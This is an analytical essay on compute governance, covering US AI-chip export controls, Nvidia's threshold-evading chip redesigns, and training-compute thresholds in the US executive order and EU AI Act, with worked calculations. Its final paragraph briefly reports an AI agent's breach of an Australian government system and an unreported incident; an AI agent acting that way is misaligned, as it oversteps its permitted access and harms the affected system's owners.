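# Elliot McKernon's review of compute governance and AI chip export controls

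## What the review is and how it treats computing power

*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* is a comparative review of AI rules in the United States, the European Union and China. Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon, of the nonprofit research group Convergence Analysis, published it in the spring of 2024, first as a series of posts and then as a single report. Part of it concerns compute, which is the computing power used to train or run AI models and the hardware that supplies it. Governments can regulate AI through compute by counting AI chips, stopping them at the border, or making developers report how much computation went into a model. This approach is usually called compute governance. When the review came out, the US relied on it more heavily than the EU or China did, through export controls on AI chips and a reporting rule for very large training runs.

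McKernon has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Manchester and worked as a science writer from 2020 before becoming a writer-researcher at Convergence Analysis. Cheng, who led the group's governance research, was previously a software engineer at Google and the blockchain company Alchemy. The group works on existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival. According to LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page, it specialises in AI strategy research.

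McKernon shares credit for the compute material with Cheng. McKernon's page on the same forum lists nine topic posts between 11 March and 10 May 2024, all written with Cheng, and the collected report on 28 May. Cheng is named first on the posts about regulatory structure, model registries and cybersecurity, which contain most of the review's compute material. Cheng alone wrote the companion study on registering AI chips, which Convergence Analysis published in April 2024. McKernon alone wrote *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations*. McKernon was also first author of *AI Model Registries*, written with Glasser and colleagues, which proposed national databases of frontier models in October 2024.

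Convergence Analysis announced the report as a primer for policymakers, researchers and others who want an overview. Cheng and McKernon chose their three governments because those governments have jurisdiction over nearly all leading AI labs and AI infrastructure. They knew of no other detailed topic-by-topic comparison. The gap was probably real, since a year later *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) still found that scholars had mostly studied the substance of each law and paid less attention to patterns across jurisdictions.

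In nearly every chapter, Cheng and McKernon explain a topic and why it might need legislation, describe the US, EU and Chinese rules, and end with a section called "Convergence's Analysis", where they point out gaps and say what they expect over the next one to five years. They intended readers to consult individual chapters, and warned that the text would go out of date.

None of the nine chapters is about compute. The material sits in four of them:

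- The chapter on the structure of AI regulation has the general argument: how governments might classify AI, where in the supply chain they might step in, and why the US chose hardware.
- The chapter on model registries, meaning government databases of AI models, has the US reporting thresholds and the plainest statement of the theme. In the forum version, Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries*, Cheng and McKernon describe the US as actively pursuing compute governance.
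- The cybersecurity chapter goes over the same thresholds again, as triggers for reporting how a developer protects its models.
- The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards mentions a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Convergence Analysis posted the structure chapter, *Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations*, on 7 May 2024. It is the only chapter without an analysis section, so readers have to infer the review's verdict on compute as a basis for regulation from its descriptions of what each government does.

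### A total and a speed

Two units recur in these rules, and they look almost alike. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and developers count FLOP to express all the work in a training run. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips. Take 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they have a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If they run flat out for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the training run comes to 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. (Real clusters fall well short of their peak speed, so real runs take longer.)

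The speed describes hardware, while the total describes a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction in a footnote and adds that the two measures can be used together, since a regulator that knows a cluster's speed can work out whether it could train a model of a given size. The paper, which Cheng and McKernon cite, has nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and is the fullest statement of the case for compute governance from that period.

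Cheng and McKernon are less careful with units. In the structure post, they give the US reporting thresholds for both computing capacity and model training in FLOP/s. That is right for capacity, but the training threshold counts total operations. A limit in FLOP/s would let a developer escape the rule by training more slowly on fewer chips. The cybersecurity chapter contains the same mistake, but the registries chapter gives the correct units.

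### Four ways to classify AI

Governments must decide how to classify AI before they can regulate it. Cheng and McKernon describe four approaches, which they say governments can overlap or layer.

A government can classify AI models by application, so that a model for patient care falls under health privacy law and one that filters résumés falls under discrimination law. This fits existing law well, but it leaves gaps when someone finds a new use, and it works poorly for large language models, which the same person may use for both medical questions and job applications. EU legislators had this problem with their AI Act and added a separate category for "general-purpose AI".

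Classification by compute sorts AI models by the computing power used to train them. The reasoning is that the models with the largest training runs pose the greatest danger, so regulators should focus on them first.

A third approach sorts by risk level, and Cheng and McKernon give three ways of measuring it. The AI company Anthropic has proposed testing models for specific dangerous capabilities and limiting development based on the results. The EU AI Act treats certain uses as inherently high-risk. The October 2023 US Executive Order on AI treats a certain amount of compute as risky enough to regulate.

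China treats AI models as one kind of algorithm, alongside recommendation feeds and translation features, and regulates them as part of a broader package of rules on digital technology.

Compute therefore appears twice, as a category of its own and as a way of measuring risk. The second description is closer to what the US order did, which was to use the amount of compute as a proxy for capabilities that are harder to observe. Measuring compute also has a practical advantage over Anthropic's approach, since a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, when there is no finished model to test. The order's lower threshold for biological data depends on the kind of data as well as the amount of compute, and Cheng and McKernon use it as their example of a hybrid.

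McKernon's review makes its case for compute in one sentence. It states that, in practice, the capabilities of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) "strongly correspond" to the amount of data and computing power used to train them, though technical research, algorithmic design and data quality heavily affect the relationship.

Sastry and colleagues supply the evidence. They report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. Companies kept buying because the results were dependable. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and model size rise, a pattern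 known as "scaling laws".

These curves are good evidence for the correlation but weaker evidence for a legal threshold. They track a general measure of error, which for language models is usually based on how well the model predicts the next word. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the curves do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, and regulators mostly care about such skills, for example the ability to help with a pathogen. Some specialised systems also perform impressively with little compute. And as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that it would once have covered. The review's caveat covers all these problems, but Cheng and McKernon do not develop it.

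### Where in the supply chain to regulate

The second idea in the structure chapter is the point of regulation, the place in the supply chain where a government applies its rules. A rule about AI could fall on the company that sells the chips, the lab that trains the model or the business that uses it. Cheng and McKernon say a government should consider how much influence it has at each point and how easily it can enforce a rule there. They think this choice and the choice of classification depend on each other. For instance, if a government uses computing power as its measure, chip sellers become an obvious target.

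The review uses the idea to explain why the three governments took different approaches. American companies held 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, and the US wanted to slow China's progress in AI, so it put its main binding rules on the vendors, distributors and exporters of those chips. It had little or no binding regulation of how companies design, share or sell models such as ChatGPT. (The chip rules have since changed. In January 2026 the Trump administration set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS.) The EU cared most about the rights of its citizens, so it put its binding rules on models, their uses and the organisations that bring them to market.

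China's Cyberspace Administration regulated AI one domain at a time: recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media such as deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Cheng and McKernon see social control and political alignment as the priority of Chinese regulation. The rules treat compute as something to encourage. McKernon writes in *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* that under the 2023 measures, the state supports innovation in chips and promotes platforms for sharing computing resources.

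This holds up well as a first sketch, but it oversimplifies the difference between the US and the EU. The EU AI Act also has a training-compute threshold for general-purpose models, and the US order placed its reporting duty on model developers, who may not sell chips. Cheng and McKernon describe that duty in the registries chapter, yet in the structure chapter they call the export controls the only binding actions the US had taken. It would be more accurate to say that the US used compute at two points. It controlled what hardware sellers could export based on the hardware's speed, and it required developers to report models based on their total training compute.

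Their explanation for the American choice could also use some qualification. They write that the US has "direct legislative control" over high-end chips because Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American. But these companies do not make most of the chips themselves. As Sastry and colleagues point out, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. American control therefore works partly through factories in other countries. Europe also had leverage, through ASML, but the AI Act does not use it. This suggests that the EU and the US chose differently more because of their priorities than because of their leverage, although national governments largely handle export licensing in Europe, which may also have kept it out of the Act.

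### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Market share explains why the US in particular could regulate chips. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues explain why anyone would start with chips by comparing compute with these other inputs on four properties, and they rate compute high on all four. One property is excludability, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. This is much harder to do with data or algorithms. The table gives their ratings on the other three properties.

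| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders find it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of the supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The review's ratings are judgements supported by physical facts. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and the data centre around it can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a power supply. Chips are also easy to withhold because two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Owners can keep data and algorithms secret, but after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and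 failed.

Computing power is also easier to measure than talent. Officials can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas the obvious measures of talent, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary between fields. The supply chain is also concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and TSMC and ASML had near-monopolies further up the chain.

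Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI as well as the computing power that goes into it. Governments normally regulate the harmful use of a product and not its ingredients, but Sastry and colleagues think rules on use would come too late for the worst risks. A regulator can still find the people responsible during training, because training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster. Running a single copy takes far less hardware, which makes individual copies very hard to trace. If someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or the developer publishes them, a regulator can no longer keep track of who is running it.

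The argument is stronger for controls on hardware than for thresholds on models. All four properties belong to chips, and customs officers can use them all. The total compute used to train a particular model is harder to measure from outside, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its machines are calculating, and most large data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI. A training threshold therefore depends on developers or cloud companies reporting honestly. Closer monitoring of their machines raises privacy and commercial secrecy problems, which Sastry and colleagues count among the main risks of compute governance.

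The supply chain also may not stay so concentrated. By early 2024 China had produced an advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones, and some critics feared that American export controls were pushing China towards independence in AI chips too. Others replied that China had been working towards that long before the controls began in October 2022.

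## US export controls on AI chips

Cheng and McKernon treat the chip controls as the core of American AI policy but give them only a few paragraphs. Writing for Convergence Analysis, they say the rules of 7 October 2022 "ban" exports of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and semiconductor expertise to China, with the aim of drastically slowing China's AI development. In a March 2024 post on Chinese regulation, McKernon calls them "strict controls", which fits the law better than "ban". McKernon covers them even more briefly there, presenting them as a response to China's growing AI industry and referring readers elsewhere for details, including to Cheng's forthcoming study of chip registration.

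The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the first rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS said the rule was meant to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, nuclear and missile design, and mass surveillance, which is a narrower purpose than slowing Chinese AI in general. But it also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which goods serve a military purpose, and the chip controls apply to every buyer in China, including ordinary internet companies. Rules that broad will slow a country's AI industry if they work at all, so the review describes the likely effect fairly.

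### The October 2022 rule

BIS required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two tests at once:

- **Speed.** The chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Bandwidth.** The chip could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

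Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a limit on operations per second alone would depend on which speed the manufacturer quoted. Multiplying that speed by the bit length of the numbers mostly removes the problem. A chip scores 4,800 whether it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The rules also tested bandwidth because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave chips idle.

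The controls nearly banned exports in practice, but legally exporters could still apply for a licence. BIS expected about 1,600 more applications a year and would review most of them under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave strong reasons not to. The difference between a ban and a licence requirement became important later, because an administration can allow exports by reviewing applications more generously, without taking the chips off the control list.

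The rule also covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. It required licences for a range of goods bound for such a machine in China. Americans also needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips there, which is presumably what Cheng and McKernon mean by "expertise".

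BIS used a foreign direct product rule to cover the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which a rule limited to shipments from the United States would have missed. This kind of rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. To be covered, a foreign-made chip must be the direct product of specified US software or technology, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or component that is going there. Chip factories all over the world use American tools and design software, so the rule can also cover chips from non-American companies.

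BIS also requires a Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with controlled American software to get a US licence before sending the design to a factory abroad. If the company has no licence, the factory is not allowed to use the design.

### How Nvidia redesigned the A100

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, shows how the two tests worked. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by the 16 bits gives 4,992, slightly above the limit. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. These figures are so close to the limits that BIS probably had the A100 in mind when it set them.

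According to Fortune (2023), the US restrictions put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales that Nvidia had been expecting from China. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia had to change just one specification to avoid the requirement. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported that Nvidia produced the A800, a version of the A100 for China, with links that run at 400 gigabytes per second. The processing speed stayed at 4,992. Nvidia made the same change to the faster H100 to produce the H800.

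This was legal and largely defeated the rule. The chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis judged that such chips performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of the two models were shipped to China. Slower links matter less than regulators assumed in the 2022 rule, because engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data.

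### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) came to much the same view in its second rule, writing that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It dropped the bandwidth test, kept the speed test under a new name, and added a measure of a chip's performance per unit of area.

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

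MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The A100's 312 trillion operations are 156 trillion such steps, so its total processing performance is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, as before. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest result. Exporters must also use the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations, not the higher speeds manufacturers advertise for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

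Performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS added this measure because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones that together are just as powerful.

The 2023 rule sorted chips into two groups, each with two alternative tests.

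| Group | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A800 exceeded both limits. Its total processing performance of 4,992 is above 4,800, which is enough to require a licence regardless of its bandwidth. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, giving a density of about 6.0, which also meets the density test. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664 at the same density and still needed a licence. Four equal chips, at 1,248 each, would have been exempt, but buyers would have needed four times as many chips and far more wiring between them.

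Exporters could send data-centre chips in the less powerful group to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and the government did not object within 25 days. BIS exempted consumer chips below 4,800. At least one gaming card was too fast for this exemption. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's list of affected products, which includes the RTX 4090 gaming card as well as the A100, A800, H100 and H800.

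The rule also extended the licence requirement to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS was worried that chips would reach China through third countries. BIS would normally approve sales there, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Nvidia was meant to have until 17 November 2023 to adjust, but Fortune (2023) reported that the government told the company in October that the restrictions applied to its main AI chips immediately. When companies asked for longer lead times after the first rule, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

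Companies also complained that the 2022 rule was complex. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. The new formulas are clearer but also easy to design around, because a manufacturer can work out in advance exactly how fast a chip is allowed to be.

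Nvidia again stayed just under the thresholds with the H20. The company rates the chip at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that BIS had removed the bandwidth measure around which Nvidia designed its earlier chips for China. This let Nvidia give the H20 fast links and fast memory, which suit it to running trained models, though it is slow for training new ones.

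### Policy since the review

Cheng and McKernon finished their account in spring 2024, and the US has since moved both to tighten and to loosen its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. Close allies would have had broad exemptions, and most other countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could buy. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

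The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for the much faster H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has a total processing performance of roughly 16,000, more than three times the limit that had blocked exports of the A800. It remained on the control list, but the administration was now willing to grant licences.

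Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance does not seem to have been the reason, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Chinese government also required import licences, and cleared the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

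A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia, and use it over the internet. BIS noted in the 2023 rule that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers to comment on possible restrictions. A rule aimed specifically at this practice took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

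Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives the cut-off as a total processing performance of 12 million, which TechCrunch estimated at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At full speed, 750 such chips would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, so fairly large training runs are still possible below the cut-off. Operators must vet their customers, and existing ones have 90 days to obtain licences.

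BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies there. It restored the older requirements for the countries on its 2023 list and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at TSMC.

The rule may still change. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared that limits would raise trade tensions with China. As of December 2026,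 the US is licensing some sales of a powerful chip to China while restricting Chinese companies' access to the same chip elsewhere.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy. Nvidia designed the H20 for them with only about 15% of the H200's total processing performance. The controls also gave these companies more reason to rent chips abroad, because they could not buy the best ones at home.

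Chinese technology companies rented computing power, which controls on chip shipments did not cover. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia that served Chinese technology companies, according to press reports that Inquisitr summarises.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount. Megaspeed is also accused of helping to divert hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for top-end chips destined for Chinese companies. The two figures are consistent, since $12 billion would buy about 340,000 chips at $35,000 each. If the accusations are true and the orders were delivered, diversion through this one company would be comparable to the entire H200 allowance of ByteDance and Tencent.

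It is harder to tell whether the controls have held back Chinese AI models, because a model's quality does not depend on chips alone. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese developers catch up this way, their progress is weak evidence that the controls failed to restrict hardware, but it means that restricting hardware is not enough to preserve a lead. None of this evidence measures the military and surveillance uses that BIS gave as its reason for the rules.

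Supporters of the controls can argue that the failures so far came from badly drawn rules and slow enforcement, which governments can fix. The A800 case fits this argument, since BIS found the gap and closed it within about a year. The rental gap is less encouraging, because BIS knew about it and the US still took three years to act. Companies can also design new chips around each revised rule, as Nvidia did with the H20. I still expect a leaky limit on hardware to have some effect, because workarounds take money and time.

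The main argument against the controls is that they give up the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, who can then use the revenue to catch up. After the first rule, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and would keep the controls as focused as possible. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, similarly argued to President Trump that American companies could help push back against Chinese rivals by competing abroad.

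The H200 episode weakens this argument, at least for now. The US offered to sell the chips, but the Chinese government rationed imports. Selling more chips can keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers only if Beijing lets them buy. Critics can answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American chips, and James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. But China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls, so they probably only sped it up, and nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

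## Training-compute thresholds in US and EU rules

Export controls restrict who can buy fast chips, but they place no duty on an American company that already has the chips and trains a dangerous model. The Biden administration used a compute threshold for such companies, an amount of training compute above which a model falls under extra legal duties. The EU also adopted a threshold, set at a tenth of the American one. Cheng and McKernon refer to the American thresholds in four chapters of their review but never give the European one.

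### The US order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department. Section 4.2(b) told the department to work out which models and clusters the duty should cover. Until it did so, three thresholds applied:

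- **Any model:** more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data**, such as DNA or proteins: more than 10²³ operations.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, in machines that sit in one data centre and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The order counted integer operations so that developers could not avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because they are much smaller than chatbots and even a small model that helps design a pathogen could do great harm.

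A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance came out, it had to report the results of any tests it had run on the dangers of biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or owned a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

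Section 4.2 imposed little more than a duty to report. It did not require companies to run the tests, and it gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU asks more of developers than the US does. Its AI Act classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this would be hard for regulators to establish case by case, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out.

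Under one of the Act's recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the total includes compute used for the main training run and for other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by testing it with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

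A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

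The EU threshold is a default that a developer or the regulator can try to overturn, whereas the US threshold alone determined which models were covered, pending a better definition from the Commerce Department. The European Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

### Where real models fall

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb that Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

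Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each a little shorter than a word on average. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

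Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months after the collected review came out. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Meta's larger model took nearly four times the compute of the EU threshold and well under half that of the American one. Once the European duties applied, Meta would have had to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but the American rule would not have required Meta to report it. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

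The American cluster threshold was matched to the model threshold. A large training run uses about 40% of a cluster's peak speed for useful work, so a cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. This rate gives the following training times.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time on a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| US threshold, any model | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
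| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 days |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days |
| US threshold, biological data | 10²³ | 42 minutes |

The cluster rule therefore covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. A slower cluster could train one by running for longer, but then the company would have to report the model itself. A company could, however, keep each site below the limit by spreading its chips over several data centres.

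### Errors in the review

Cheng and McKernon confuse total compute with computing speed in the cybersecurity chapter, giving the threshold for models as 10²⁶ FLOP/s. They carried the mistake over from the original post, Convergence Analysis' *Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Models*.

Read literally, as a speed of 10²⁶ FLOP/s, the chapter's threshold is one that no company could ever reach. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reaching that speed would take 100 billion of them. At 25 megawatts for every 20,000 chips, they would draw about 125 terawatts, some 35 times the world's average electricity generation. A machine that fast would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one second. Readers who know the field will correct the unit automatically, but a policymaker new to it may not.

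The chapters are also inconsistent about whom the rule covered. In the registries chapter, Cheng and McKernon write that no existing model reached the threshold, and that the requirements would not take effect until the next generation of models arrived in 2024 or 2025. In the cybersecurity chapter, they write that the threshold excluded "all but the top 3-4 labs at this time", which implies that three or four labs were already covered.

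The order's text partly reconciles these statements, because the order applied to planned training as well as finished models. A lab preparing a run above 10²⁶ FLOP had to report before any such model existed. The cybersecurity chapter is therefore more accurate about who was affected, though it gives no source for its estimate of three or four labs. The claim about timing is wrong, because in January 2024, months before the review appeared, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report.

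At least one existing model exceeded the lower threshold, the one for biological models. In 2023, the Chinese company BioMap described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the threshold. As a Chinese company, BioMap did not have to report to the US government.

The collected report's omission of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold matters more than any of this. The figure appears there only as an estimate of the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Convergence Analysis' *AI Disclosures* comes closest to stating the rule. It explains that a provider must notify the Commission when its model has "high impact capabilities", but omits the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to have them. Convergence Analysis' *AI Safety Evaluations* also omits the figure.

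In the registries chapter, Cheng and McKernon contrast the US, which selects models by "raw performance metrics", with the EU and China, which select them by use. This comparison is mistaken, because training compute is an input rather than a measure of performance, and the EU also uses it to select its most heavily regulated general-purpose models. They also miss a difference between the US and EU thresholds. By their own estimate, GPT-4 was at about the EU threshold, while the general US threshold was ten times higher, so the EU rule was aimed at the frontier models of 2023 and the US rule at their successors.

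The review understandably uses article numbers from drafts of the EU AI Act, since the EU published the official text only in July 2024. Readers today need to convert them to the final numbering.

| Subject | Number in the review | Number in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 52 | 50 |
| Which models have systemic risk | 52a | 51 |
| Notifying the Commission | 52b | 52 |
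| Duties for all general-purpose models | 52c | 53 |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | 52d | 55 |

### What happened to the thresholds

Cheng and McKernon warned that a new president can easily reverse even binding executive orders. Within eight months, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the order as having been the country's main framework for regulating frontier AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it.

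The European duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) page on the amendment explains.

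It is still unclear whether the duties produce much information. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and has not disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government system. The duty to report depends on how the Act defines a "serious incident", and lawyers can read that definition narrowly, so a company that the threshold correctly identifies may still not inform the regulator.

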